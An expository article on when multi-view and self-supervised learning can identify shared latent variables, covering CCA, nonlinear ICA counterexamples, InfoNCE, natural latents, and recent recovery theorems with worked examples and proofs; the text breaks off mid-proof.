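# Identifiability of Shared Latent Variables in Multi-View and Self-Supervised Learning, and Its Bearing on Natural Latents

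## Views, latent variables and the two conditions for a natural latent

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed data. Researchers use the term "views" for different observations of the same thing, such as two photographs of an object, a picture and its caption, or recordings of one speaker on two microphones. They ask what the views have in common and whether data alone can reveal it. In 1936, Harold Hotelling proposed a linear method called canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of each of two sets of variables so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. One of his examples used schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace later work on the problem in statistics, information theory, engineering and machine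 learning, with few explicit links between the fields.

Identifiability theory gives conditions under which data determine a latent variable, up to some transformation that the theorist is willing to ignore. In their theory of natural latents, John Wentworth and David Lorell instead start from two properties that a latent variable may have, and derive that any two variables with both properties carry the same information. If networks trained on pairs of views recover variables with these properties, then separately trained networks, and perhaps people, should end up with concepts that translate into one another. So it matters how far the assumptions of the identifiability theorems imply the two properties.

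### Two photographs of one mug

In machine learning, data augmentation creates multiple views of the same object by randomly altering an image. For example, a program might crop a photograph of a mug on a desk at random, perhaps flip it, and distort its colours. Repeating this on the original photograph with new random choices produces a second view of the mug.

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, model augmentation through latents. A vector z lists the facts behind the picture, such as the mug's shape, its position in the frame and the colour of the light. A mixing function f, the same for every picture, turns those facts into an image, x = f(z). An augmented image is x̃ = f(z̃), where z̃ agrees exactly with z in one block of coordinates, the content c, and may differ in the rest, the style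 s. The program itself alters only pixels, and the change in the latents is the one that would make f produce the altered image. This change is well defined because they assume f is smooth and invertible. Invertibility is a strong assumption because it means that a single image determines every latent, which is false for a photograph in which the mug hides its own handle.

What counts as content depends on the augmentation at least as much as on the object in the image. Colour distortion changes the object's colours but not its position, so position is content when colour distortion is the only augmentation. Position becomes style if flips and crops are added, because they move the object, though a flip leaves its colours unchanged. The set-up for a picture and its caption is looser, because each view has its own mixing function and usually some private factors that affect only that view,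 such as the caption's wording.

An encoder g, nearly always a neural network, maps in the opposite direction, from an image x to a shorter vector g(x), the image's representation. Training uses pairs of images but not c itself. The theoretical question is how g(x) relates to c after training.

### Recovery up to a class of transformations

In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) use the strict statistical definition, under which a model is identifiable if two different parameter settings can never produce the same distribution of observations. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation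 of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. This is a property of the model, so neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can recover μ and σ separately.

Latent-variable models rarely pass the strict test, if only because the units and order of the latents are arbitrary. Theorists therefore choose a class of transformations in advance and ignore differences within it. A model is identifiable up to that class if any two versions of it that produce the same data distribution have latents related by a transformation in the class. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, express this as an equivalence relation between pairs, each consisting of a mixing function and a distribution over latents. Identifiability up to a larger class is a weaker result. Four classes recur in the literature, illustrated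 below for a mug with two latents, its height h and its width w.

| Class | What a model might recover instead of (h, w) | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | (h + w)/√2 and (h − w)/√2 | Distances between mugs; the separate axes do not |
| Affine map | 2h + w + 3 and w | Whatever a linear readout can extract |
| Element-wise map | log h and w³, in either order | The separation of the two factors; their scales do not |
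| Invertible function of a block | Any pair of numbers that determines both h and w, and nothing else | The information in the block as a whole |

Every rotation is an affine map. Element-wise maps can rescale a factor nonlinearly, which affine maps cannot, but they never mix factors, so neither class contains the other. The block class, which von Kügelgen and colleagues use, contains all the others when they act on the same block. They call the content block-identified when the learned representation equals h(c) for some invertible function h, so that it holds all of the information about the content and no information about anything else. This does not guarantee that any single coordinate of the representation corresponds to a single factor such as height.

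The word "identifiable" is also ambiguous in a way that matters for claims about trained networks. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings that earlier authors tended to treat as one. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs give the same representation, up to the chosen class. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches some latent in the process that generated the data, which agreement between runs does not guarantee.

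### Why single views do not suffice

The oldest identifiability results of this kind come from independent component analysis (ICA), which assumes that the latents are statistically independent and tries to unmix them. If the mixing function is linear and at most one latent is Gaussian, ICA recovers the latents up to their order and scale. If the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, ICA fails because there are always infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed this in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* and described how to construct families of these solutions.

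A small example shows how bad the problem is. Suppose that photographs of mugs vary only in the mug's height h and the brightness b of the light. The two are independent, and both are expressed as percentiles, so each is uniform between 0 and 1. In model A, every photograph is f(h, b).

We build model B by converting both percentiles to standard Gaussian scores, rotating the pair of scores by 45 degrees, and converting back to percentiles. For example, a mug at the 84th percentile for height, photographed in light at the 50th percentile for brightness, has scores of about 1 and 0. After the rotation they are about 0.71 and 0.71, which puts both of the new latents at the 76th percentile. Rotating two independent standard Gaussians yields two independent standard Gaussians, so the new latents h′ and b′ are again independent and uniform. Model B's mixing function undoes these steps and then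 applies f. The two models therefore generate exactly the same photographs with the same probabilities, but they assign different latents to nearly every photograph. Gresele and colleagues discuss this construction as the "rotated-Gaussian" map. It works for any smooth distribution of independent latents, because such latents can always be converted to Gaussian scores and back.

Another recipe goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952 and is in some ways more damaging. It starts with two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, and keeps x₁ as one component. The other component is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same value of x₁. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the same steps could begin with any transformation of the data and make that transformation an independent component, so requiring independence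 excludes almost nothing.

Later work extended the negative result to deep generative models. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that no fixed prior distribution over the latents makes such a model identifiable, whether or not the latents are independent under that prior. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) shows that methods for separating factors without labels cannot distinguish between equivalent models using x alone, so the output of any such method must mix the factors of at least one of them.

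These theorems allow any mixing function, and restricting it can help with identification. In two dimensions, for example, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (angle-preserving) and some other assumptions hold. Real networks are also more likely to learn some functions than others, so they may sometimes recover the latent variables in practice even without a guarantee of identifiability.

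The other solution is to drop the assumption that the data are independent samples of a single view. Suppose the photographs come in pairs, where both photographs in a pair show the same mug but their brightnesses are independent. In model A, the height matches exactly within every pair. In model B, neither latent matches, because each is a mixture of height and brightness. If we know that one latent must match exactly while the other varies freely, we can reject model B. Time series, class labels and other side information can serve a similar purpose. Khemakhem and colleagues use a label or time index to recover the latents up to an affine map followed or preceded by element-wise functions.

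### InfoNCE: alignment, collapse and spread

Contrastive learning is a common way to train on pairs in practice, and InfoNCE is its standard loss. Let the encoder g output vectors of length 1, and write

s(x, y) = exp( g(x)·g(y) / τ ),

where the dot product measures similarity and τ is a positive constant, the temperature. For a matching pair (x, x̃) and M non-matching images x₁, …, x_M from the dataset, the loss is

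L = −E log [ s(x, x̃) / ( s(x, x̃) + Σᵢ s(x, xᵢ) ) ].

The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier would assign to the true partner among the M + 1 candidates. As *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) recounts, van den Oord and colleagues introduced the loss in 2018 with this interpretation. They also showed that minimising it maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the views. However, *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) cites evidence that tighter bounds can produce worse representations, and studies the loss itself rather than the bound.

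Their main theorem concerns the limit of many negatives, the non-matching images. As M grows, L − log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[ g(x)·g(x̃) ] + E log E′[ s(x, x′) ],

where the inner average E′ runs over an independently drawn image x′. The term on the left is lowest exactly when matching images get identical vectors, a condition that Wang and Isola call perfect alignment. On its own this term is useless as a training signal, since an encoder that sends every image to one and the same vector is perfectly aligned. That failure is called collapse, and the term on the right prevents it. It is lowest when the vectors spread uniformly over the sphere, and *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) includes a proof that no other distribution does as well.

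With two-dimensional vectors and τ = 0.5, a collapsed encoder gives −2 for the left term and +2 for the right, for a total of 0. An aligned encoder whose vectors cover the circle evenly gives −2 and about +0.82, for a total of about −1.18.

Wang and Isola also show that, on a finite dataset, the right-hand term equals a constant minus an estimate of the representation's entropy. Entropy here measures how much the vectors vary, so the negatives push the encoder to keep as much information as alignment permits. They also trained encoders on STL-10, an image dataset, using direct measures of alignment and uniformity with separate weights. Weighting alignment much more heavily produced total collapse, but accuracy varied fairly little with the weights as long as their ratio stayed below about 4.

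All results derived from this limit require caution, because no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a finite set of photographs. Alignment maps each photograph to a single point, and finitely many points do not cover a sphere evenly. Theorems about InfoNCE therefore usually describe its population optimum, the encoder that minimises the loss given unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

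### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines two conditions on the joint probability distribution of views X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent Λ. The definitions don't involve encoders or losses.

Mediation holds when the views are independent of one another given Λ:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

A latent that satisfies this condition is a mediator. Once we know its value, one view does not further help us predict another. For example, the bias of a die is a mediator between rolls.

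Redundancy holds when each view determines Λ without help from the others. There are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that, with probability 1,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent a redund. Their example is the colour of a bicycle, insofar as any small patch of a picture of it reveals the colour. Perfect alignment is the same condition for two views. If an encoder g satisfies g(x) = g(x̃) for every matching pair, its output is a redund.

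Each condition is easy to satisfy by itself. A constant is a redund over any set of views, since it can be computed from any of them. X₁ itself is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once it is known. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions at once, which is much harder. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, with well-separated chunks of the gas as the views. Any chunk gives nearly the same temperature reading, and the detailed states of the chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

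A toy example from Karakasis and Saad satisfies both conditions exactly. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits, with X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). The bit A is a natural latent because both views contain it and, given A, only the unrelated bits B and C remain. The pair (A, B) is a mediator but not a redund, because X₂ contains no information about B.

The mug's height is likewise a natural latent if it is the same in both photographs, the mug's brightness varies independently between them, and f is invertible.

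### A mediator determines every redund

The central theorem of *Natural Latents* connects the two conditions. If Λ is a mediator over some views and Λ′ is a redund over the same views, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but when the conditions hold exactly, a few lines of probability are enough.

Take any two of the views. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) and also Λ′ = f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and functions of independent variables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent given Λ as well. But these are the same variable. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, and only something with no remaining randomness can be that. To see why, fix a value λ of the mediator and let p be the probability that Λ′ takes some particular value v given λ. The probability that "both copies" equal v is p, since there is really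 only one variable, and it is also p × p, by independence. So p = p², and p is 0 or 1. For each λ, exactly one value of Λ′ has probability 1, and the rule that takes λ to that value is the function the theorem promises. (This is the argument for discrete variables; for continuous ones it goes through event by event.)

In the language of information theory the proof takes one line:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I( f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | Λ ) ≤ I( X₁; X₂ | Λ ) = 0.

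H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ′, and I is the dependence that remains between two variables. The inequality holds because applying functions to variables cannot create dependence. Wentworth and Lorell also give error bounds for conditions that hold only approximately.

Suppose Λ is a natural latent. Because it is a redund, every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. The argument that good predictors must carry natural latents rests on this result. Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every redund, so it is the largest redund. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same views, each is a function of the other, so they differ only by an invertible relabelling.

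This is an identifiability result. The data distribution is the joint distribution of the views, the class of transformations is the invertible relabellings, and any two models whose latents are natural must agree up to such a relabelling. The theorem needs no assumption about the mixing function, which may be discontinuous, differ between views, or add noise to the latent. The latents need not be independent or have a known dimension. The 1999 counterexample does not contradict the theorem, because the rotated latents h′ and b′ differ between two photographs of one mug and so are not redunds.

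The theorem is general, but it requires every view to reveal the latent without error. This redundancy condition partly replaces the invertibility assumed in ICA. The theorem also doesn't separate the components of a natural latent. If height and glaze colour are both constant across views, the natural latent is the pair of them, determined only up to an invertible transformation of the pair, as with block-identifiability.

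The result has a converse, which explains why Wentworth and Lorell single out these conditions. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the distribution of the views but explain it with different latents, both of them mediators. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. She has this guarantee if her latent is natural. Conversely, if she has the guarantee, it must hold when Bob uses X₁ as his latent and when he uses X₂, since both are mediators. Her latent is then a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which makes it a redund. Since it is also a mediator, it is a natural latent. The argument assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same views.

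The theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many pairs of views have none. The common part, which Peter Gács and János Körner defined in 1973, is the most informative exact redund of a set of views. For discrete views it always exists and is unique up to relabelling, though it may be a constant. Since a natural latent is the largest redund, it must be the common part. A natural latent therefore exists exactly when the common part is also a mediator.

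Karakasis and Saad state the equivalent test in bits. The entropy of the common part never exceeds the mutual information between two views, and the two are equal only when the views are independent given the common part. In the example with X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C), both quantities are 1 bit. If the views are instead the products A·B and A·C, A is still a mediator, but a view equal to 0 no longer determines A. All four combinations of values now occur, so the only exact redund is a constant, with an entropy of 0, while the mutual information is about 0.07 bits. The common part of two imperfectly correlated Gaussian variables is also a constant, even though their mutual information can be arbitrarily large.

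## The view that a shared factor can be recovered when it alone links the views

When a person speaks, sensors on the tongue and lips can track movement while a microphone records sound. The two recordings look very different, but they change at the same moments because the same speech produces both. Researchers who study such pairs argue that the pairing can replace labels. It also avoids the need to choose in advance which changes are irrelevant, as someone designing an augmentation must.

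If only one factor links the sound to the movements, that factor is a mediator and therefore determines every redund, including any code that two encoders compute identically from the two recordings. Guaranteeing that such a code keeps all of the factor is harder. Theorems from 2021 and 2023 offer two different guarantees.

### From canonical correlation to deep networks

For two views x₁ and x₂, each with mean zero, Hotelling's canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the matrices Q₁ and Q₂ that maximise

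E[ (Q₁ᵀx₁) · (Q₂ᵀx₂) ].

Each projected vector must have uncorrelated components with variance 1, a constraint known as whitening. Because of whitening, CCA selects components by how well they match the other view, regardless of how strong they are within their own. It can therefore find a weak shared signal beneath strong private ones. Karakasis and Saad give the example of a mobile phone near the boundary between two cells. Both base stations receive its signal weakly, beneath much stronger signals from nearby phones, but each of those stronger signals reaches only one station.

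Francis Bach and Michael Jordan later connected CCA to a hidden-cause model in which each view is a linear function of one shared vector, plus a constant and its own Gaussian noise. Karakasis and Saad explain that fitting this model by maximum likelihood gives Hotelling's directions. The best estimate of the shared vector from either view is a linear function of that view's CCA projections.

In 1992, Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton applied the same idea to nonlinear networks. They used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns that show depth only through small horizontal shifts between the left and right images. One network received a small patch of the stereo pair and a second received the neighbouring patch. Training maximised the mutual information between their outputs. Because the dots were random, neighbouring patches had little in common except the depth of the surface,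 and the outputs came to represent depth.

Kernel versions of CCA began to appear in 2000, and in 2013 Galen Andrew and colleagues introduced deep CCA, which replaces each matrix with a neural network. *Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Benton, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2017) extended deep CCA to any number of views and tried it on speech, using acoustic and articulatory measurements. Nonlinear methods suit speech because different shapes of the vocal tract can produce nearly the same sound.

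### Perfect correlation with part of the factor missing

The recent theorems share a model of how the views arise. View k is

x_k = v_k(g, p_k),

where g is the shared factor, and p_k and v_k are the private factor and mixing function of view k. In this literature, g stands for the shared factor and not for an encoder, so let e_k be the encoder for view k.

A small example shows why maximising correlation is not enough. Let g be one of four equally likely vowels, numbered 0 to 3, and let each view be x_k = g + p_k, where p₁ and p₂ are independent and uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. Rounding either view to the nearest whole number gives the vowel without error.

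We can compare two encoders that each output one number. The fine encoder rounds the view and outputs (2g − 3)/√5, which is different for every vowel. The coarse encoder outputs −1 for vowels 0 and 1, and +1 for vowels 2 and 3. Each encoder's output has mean 0 and variance 1 and is identical across views, so both achieve the maximum correlation of 1. However, the coarse encoder loses one of the two bits in g.

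Three whitened outputs would solve the problem for four vowels, since three uncorrelated functions of g cannot all give the same value to two different vowels. If g is continuous, no finite number of outputs is enough, because they could all be functions of |g|, for example, which doesn't preserve the sign of g.

### Recovery with an invertible encoder

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, rule out coarse solutions by requiring the encoder to preserve all the information in each view. They consider two views and assume that g, p₁ and p₂ are continuous and independent of one another. Both mixing functions must be smooth and invertible, so each view determines both g and its private factor. The number of components in each factor must also be known.

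Each encoder outputs a private block and a shared block with as many components as g. Training maximises the correlation between the two shared blocks, subject to whitening and to each encoder as a whole being invertible. The theorem states that, with unlimited data, every optimal shared block equals γ(g) for some invertible function γ, which means that g is block-identified. In the speech example, g includes everything that affects both recordings, such as the speaker's identity and speaking rate, and the theorem does not guarantee that these can be separated from the phoneme.

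The proof has three steps.

1. If the shared blocks have D components, whitening makes the average squared distance between them equal to 2D minus twice the correlation objective. Maximising correlation is therefore the same as minimising distance. Zero distance is possible, because each encoder can invert its mixing function and output a whitened version of g. Every optimal pair of encoders must then agree exactly.

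2. Write each shared block as a function of the latents, so that agreement means h₁(g, p₁) = h₂(g, p₂). Hold g and p₂ fixed and vary p₁. The right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. Hence h₁ depends only on g, and by the same argument so does h₂. Since they agree, they are one function, γ.

3. Consider the matrix of derivatives of the full encoder output with respect to (g, p₁). By the second step, the derivatives of the shared block with respect to p₁ are all zero. The determinant of the whole matrix is then the determinant for the shared block times the determinant for the private block. The product is not zero because the encoder is invertible, so neither factor is zero, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that γ is invertible.

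The third step has a small gap, because a non-zero determinant guarantees only that γ is one-to-one near each point. This makes γ one-to-one everywhere if g is a single number that ranges over an interval. If g has more components, γ could give the same output for distant values of g, unless the encoder's outputs also fill their whole space.

The second step requires only that every value of p₁ can occur with every value of p₂ once g is fixed. This condition is weaker than full independence, and it allows the private factors to depend on g.

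To recover the private factors as well, Lyu and colleagues add the constraint that the shared and private blocks within each view must be independent. Recovering g does not require this constraint. Their second theorem states that, under the constraint, each private block is an invertible function of p_k alone.

As stated, the second theorem fails for private factors with two or more components. Let p₁ be a pair of independent standard Gaussians, and let the private block be that pair rotated by an angle of g radians. The rotated pair has the same distribution for every g, so it is independent of g and satisfies the constraint. The encoder is still invertible, because the angle can be recovered from the shared block. But the private block is a function of both p₁ and g. This counterexample is related to the rotated-Gaussian construction for which single-view ICA fails, and it does not affect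 the theorem's result for g.

The constraint can still help in practice. Lyu and colleagues trained on pictures of car models, where the horizontal viewing angle was private, and generated new pictures by combining the shared block of one car with the private block of another. With a penalty for dependence between the blocks, the new pictures showed the first car at the second car's angle. Without the penalty, the private block sometimes also carried information about the type of car or the camera's elevation.

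They also bound the error from a finite sample, measured as the average squared derivative of the learned shared block with respect to the private factor. This error reflects how much private information gets into the block. If the network class can represent the solution and is not too complex, the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the number of pairs, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as much data. The bound assumes that the encoder is invertible.

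The theorem fails without continuity, as the vowel example shows. Split g into a high bit, which separates vowels 0 and 1 from vowels 2 and 3, and a low bit, which indicates whether the vowel's number is odd. An encoder can put the high bit in the shared block and the low bit plus p_k in the private block. This encoder is invertible, its shared blocks agree perfectly across views, and its shared and private blocks are independent, yet it puts half of the shared information in the private block. Karakasis and Saad note a similar failure when the number of shared components is unknown, since the method never compares the two private blocks.

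### Recovery by predicting the other views

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis*, drop the private blocks. Their theorem covers any number of views and makes weaker assumptions about how the views arise. The private factors may depend on g, as long as they are independent of one another once g is known. For example, background noise in the two recordings may be greater for some vowels than for others. The mixing functions need not be smooth, and each view only has to determine g, not its private factor. These assumptions already make g a natural latent over the views.

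Let ĝ be the learned version of the shared factor. Every encoder must output exactly ĝ from its own view, and ĝ must be whitened. Among all solutions that meet these constraints, training picks the one from which decoders w_k can best reconstruct the views, by minimising

Σ_k E‖ w_k(ĝ) − x_k ‖².

Exact agreement implies that ĝ = γ(g) for some function γ, by the same reasoning as in the second step of the earlier proof. This time, γ could still be coarse. For a given γ, the best decoder outputs the average of x_k among all cases with the same value of γ(g). The error cannot fall below that of a decoder that knows g itself, and an invertible γ achieves that minimum. So at every optimum,

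E[x_k | γ(g)] = E[x_k | g] for every view k.

The theorem's last assumption is that the conditional means of the views, taken together, are an invertible function of g. Since γ(g) determines these means, and they determine g, γ must be invertible.

In the vowel example, the mean of x_k given g is g itself, so the assumption holds. Reconstruction error distinguishes the two encoders, which correlation could not do. With the fine encoder, a decoder can predict each view with a mean squared error of about 0.053, the variance of the private factor. With the coarse encoder, the decoder's best predictions are 0.5 and 2.5, and the error rises to about 0.303.

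In a variant of this example, the vowels have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each view is the vowel's size multiplied by an independent random sign. The absolute value of either view still gives the vowel, but the mean of each view is 0 for every vowel. No code for the vowel therefore improves on predicting 0, and fine and coarse encoders do equally well on the objective. Recording each view as the pair (x_k, |x_k|) would fix this without adding any information, because the mean of |x_k| depends on the vowel. The condition therefore depends on the numerical representation of the views as well as the information in them.

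For practical training, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos replace ĝ in the reconstruction term with the code from a different view. The sound code must help reconstruct the movements, and the movement code must help reconstruct the sound. This keeps private information out of the codes. Once g is known, for example, room noise in the sound recording carries no information about the tongue, so including it in the sound code cannot reduce the error on the tongue movements. Training an ordinary autoencoder favors encoding the noise, because each view is reconstructed from its own code and the noise is part of the view.

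Private information does not help cross-reconstruction, but it can remain in the codes because a decoder can ignore part of its input. Requiring the codes to agree removes it. In practice, the method penalises disagreement instead of forbidding it, weighting reconstruction by λ and agreement by 1 − λ. The theorem covers only exact agreement with unlimited data, since flexible networks can also make codes agree by memorising a finite set of pairs.

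### Tests on weak signals and speech

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos tested the practical method on artificial data in which the shared factor was one of four categories. The shared signal had about 1/63 the power of the private signal, and the private factors depended on the category. After training, they grouped the codes into four clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the categories.

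They also used real recordings of sound and articulation, training on five speakers and testing on others. They measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the phoneme from the codes. The table gives this accuracy for values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9, or a single number for methods without λ.

| What the method reconstructs | Categories, artificial data | Phonemes, real speech |
|---|---|---|
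| Nothing (linear CCA) | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Nothing (deep CCA) | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Each view from its own single code | 0.96 to 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Each view from its own shared and private blocks | 0.97 to 0.75 | 0.60 throughout |
| Each view from the other views' codes | 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.51 to 0.63 |

On the artificial data, putting more weight on reconstructing a view from its own code badly damaged the result, as one would expect if strong private information entered the code. The damage was much smaller with cross-reconstruction. Deep CCA reached 0.97 without any reconstruction, so coarse solutions were not much of a practical problem there. Adding the independence penalty from Lyu and colleagues reduced accuracy to about 0.4 at every λ. The data violated the independence assumption behind that penalty, though the researchers tried only one non-zero weight for it.

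In the speech test, cross-reconstruction gave the highest accuracy but not the highest correlation between codes, which suggests that a high correlation is weak evidence that the codes are useful. Its lead in accuracy was small and appeared only at the largest λ.

The speech test also used labels. Because the speaker's identity links sound to movement just as the phoneme does, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos followed earlier work and supplied the phoneme labels as a third view during training. The labels contain no information about the speaker, so only the phoneme links all three views.

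### What further views add

Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, study what a third view contributes when every view is noisy. In their model, view i is

x_i = v_i(s_i), with s_i = A_i g + ε_i,

where v_i is smooth and invertible, the matrix A_i determines which combinations of the shared components reach the view, and ε_i is private noise. The main theorems assume that g and the noise are independent standard Gaussians. Since the noise mixes with the signal before v_i acts, no view determines g exactly, and correlations stay below 1.

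For two views, CCA recovers the directions within each s_i that correlate with the other view, up to a rotation after whitening. The Gaussian assumption makes this result much more specific than recovery up to an arbitrary invertible function. If two standard Gaussians have correlation ρ, then their degree-n Hermite polynomials have correlation ρⁿ. Nonlinear distortion therefore always weakens the correlation, so for any single shared direction CCA selects the undistorted version.

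When the views share several directions, an encoder can still learn a distorted version of a strongly correlated direction instead of a more weakly correlated one. Suppose that two directions have correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 between the views. The square of the first, once centred and scaled, has a correlation of 0.81, so an encoder with two outputs would learn the first direction and its square, and miss the second direction. Han and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the weakest correlation to exceed the square of the strongest. A second correlation of 0.85 would meet this condition. In their simulations, the worst-recovered direction was far from the truth when the condition failed, and the error dropped sharply once it held.

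With three or more views, the theory identifies the directions in each view that correlate with every other view. To find them, one takes the set of directions that view shares with each of the others and keeps the intersection. In practice, Han and colleagues average the projections onto these sets, which leaves a direction unchanged if it belongs to all of them and shrinks it otherwise.

The experiments used three views and measured the angle between the learned shared directions and the true ones. For CCA, the average angle was about 5 degrees on artificial data and about 8 degrees on rendered images. InfoNCE did almost as well in both cases, so recovery does not seem to depend on using correlation as the loss. Barlow Twins, a related method that trains matching outputs to correlate and all other pairs of outputs not to, was off by more than 30 degrees on average. The finite-sample theorem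 shows that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n with n samples, but it covers only encoders that are already fixed and optimal, not the training of the networks.

Under this definition, an extra view can remove directions from the intersection but never add any. This helps discard the speaker's identity from a phoneme code, but one view in which the phoneme is inaudible also removes the phoneme from the intersection, even if all the other views record it clearly.

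## The view that self-supervised learning recovers whatever augmentation leaves unchanged

An extra view can only shrink the part that all the views share, so researchers can use data augmentation to create views and choose what to remove from that part. Colour distortion removes colour from what two images of a mug have in common, and cropping removes position. What remains, the content, is a redund by construction, because it can be determined from any one image and no augmentation alters it. In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, contrastive training recovers all of the content and nothing else.

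### What an augmentation may change

The model has n_c content variables and n_s style variables, with a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere. An augmentation gives new values to a random subset of the style variables and leaves everything else unchanged. The subset is random because not every augmentation affects all of the style.

Style can depend on content. In the scenes that von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered for their experiments, a hare's colour tends to match its surroundings, while a cow's does not. Content variables can also depend on one another, as the height and width of mugs do. ICA rules out both kinds of dependence. In the model, content cannot depend causally on style, because changing the style would then change the content. An augmented image can then be read as a counterfactual, the picture that would have resulted if only the style had been changed.

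A code containing only content can therefore still predict style, just as knowing that an animal is a hare helps us guess its colour. The two images can also remain dependent even when the content is known, because an augmentation copies part of the style and may base the new values of the rest on the old ones.

The theorems also require each style variable to have a positive probability of changing, alone or together with others. When a subset changes, its new values must have a smooth density that is positive throughout some region around the old values. Some ordinary augmentations don't meet these conditions. A horizontal flip alone changes the mug's position but not its distance from the centre line. Shifting the whole frame moves both a mug and a spoon but keeps the gap between them the same. In each case, some function of the style is unchanged by every augmentation, so an encoder can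 align on it as easily as on the content.

### Three theorems

The three theorems all conclude that the content is block-identified, but they concern different kinds of training.

The generative theorem applies to models of the whole process that generates the images. Suppose the fitted model has the right number of style variables, satisfies the assumptions above, and exactly reproduces the joint distribution of original and augmented images. Then the content it infers from an image is an invertible function of the true content. The theorem requires a model that can generate the images, but most self-supervised methods train only an encoder.

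The invertible-encoder theorem applies to a smooth, invertible encoder with as many outputs as there are latents. Training minimises the average squared distance between the first n_c outputs for the two images:

E‖ g(x)₁:ₙc − g(x̃)₁:ₙc ‖².

An invertible encoder cannot collapse, since it preserves all the information in the image. Every minimiser block-identifies the content in those n_c outputs, but the other outputs may contain content as well as style. If the mug's height h is the content and the brightness b is the style, an encoder can output h and b + h. This encoder is invertible and its first output aligns perfectly, but its second output mixes the two factors.

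Popular contrastive methods such as SimCLR do not use invertible encoders. The maximum-entropy theorem covers smooth encoders that need not be invertible and that output n_c numbers, each between 0 and 1. It concerns the minimisers of

E‖ g(x) − g(x̃) ‖² − H(g(x)),

where H is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. The distance term rewards alignment and the entropy term rewards spread. InfoNCE approaches this form as the number of negatives grows, if it measures similarity by negative squared distance, which is why von Kügelgen and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of SimCLR's success. Of the three theorems, this one makes the weakest demands on the encoder and is the closest to practice.

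### Why the optimum contains only content

The proof of the maximum-entropy theorem first shows that the loss cannot fall below 0. The squared distance in the loss is never negative. The loss subtracts the differential entropy, which is never above 0 for numbers confined to a unit cube and equals 0 only for the uniform distribution.

Some encoder reaches 0. It inverts f to extract the content and then applies Darmois's recipe, which converts each content variable in turn to its percentile given the earlier ones. The outputs are uniform by construction, and they agree across each pair because the content does. Because this encoder is both perfectly aligned and exactly uniform, every minimiser must be too. The proof uses the recipe only to show that a perfect encoder exists.

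The next step shows that a perfectly aligned encoder's output cannot depend on style. For recordings with separate private factors, Lyu and colleagues could hold one factor fixed and vary the other over its whole range. Augmentation does not allow this, because the new style may always lie close to the old one, so the argument has to work locally.

The encoder's output is a smooth function h(c, s) of content c and style s. Suppose that at some point it changes with one style variable, say brightness. Then one coordinate of h strictly increases or strictly decreases with brightness over a small interval, so a brightness from the upper half of that interval and one from the lower half give different outputs when everything else is equal. By continuity, the outputs still differ if all the latents move slightly. Such pairs occur with positive probability, because every style variable has some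 chance of changing and its new values can fall anywhere close to the old ones. The encoder is then not perfectly aligned, which contradicts the first part of the proof. The output must therefore be a function of the content alone, h(c).

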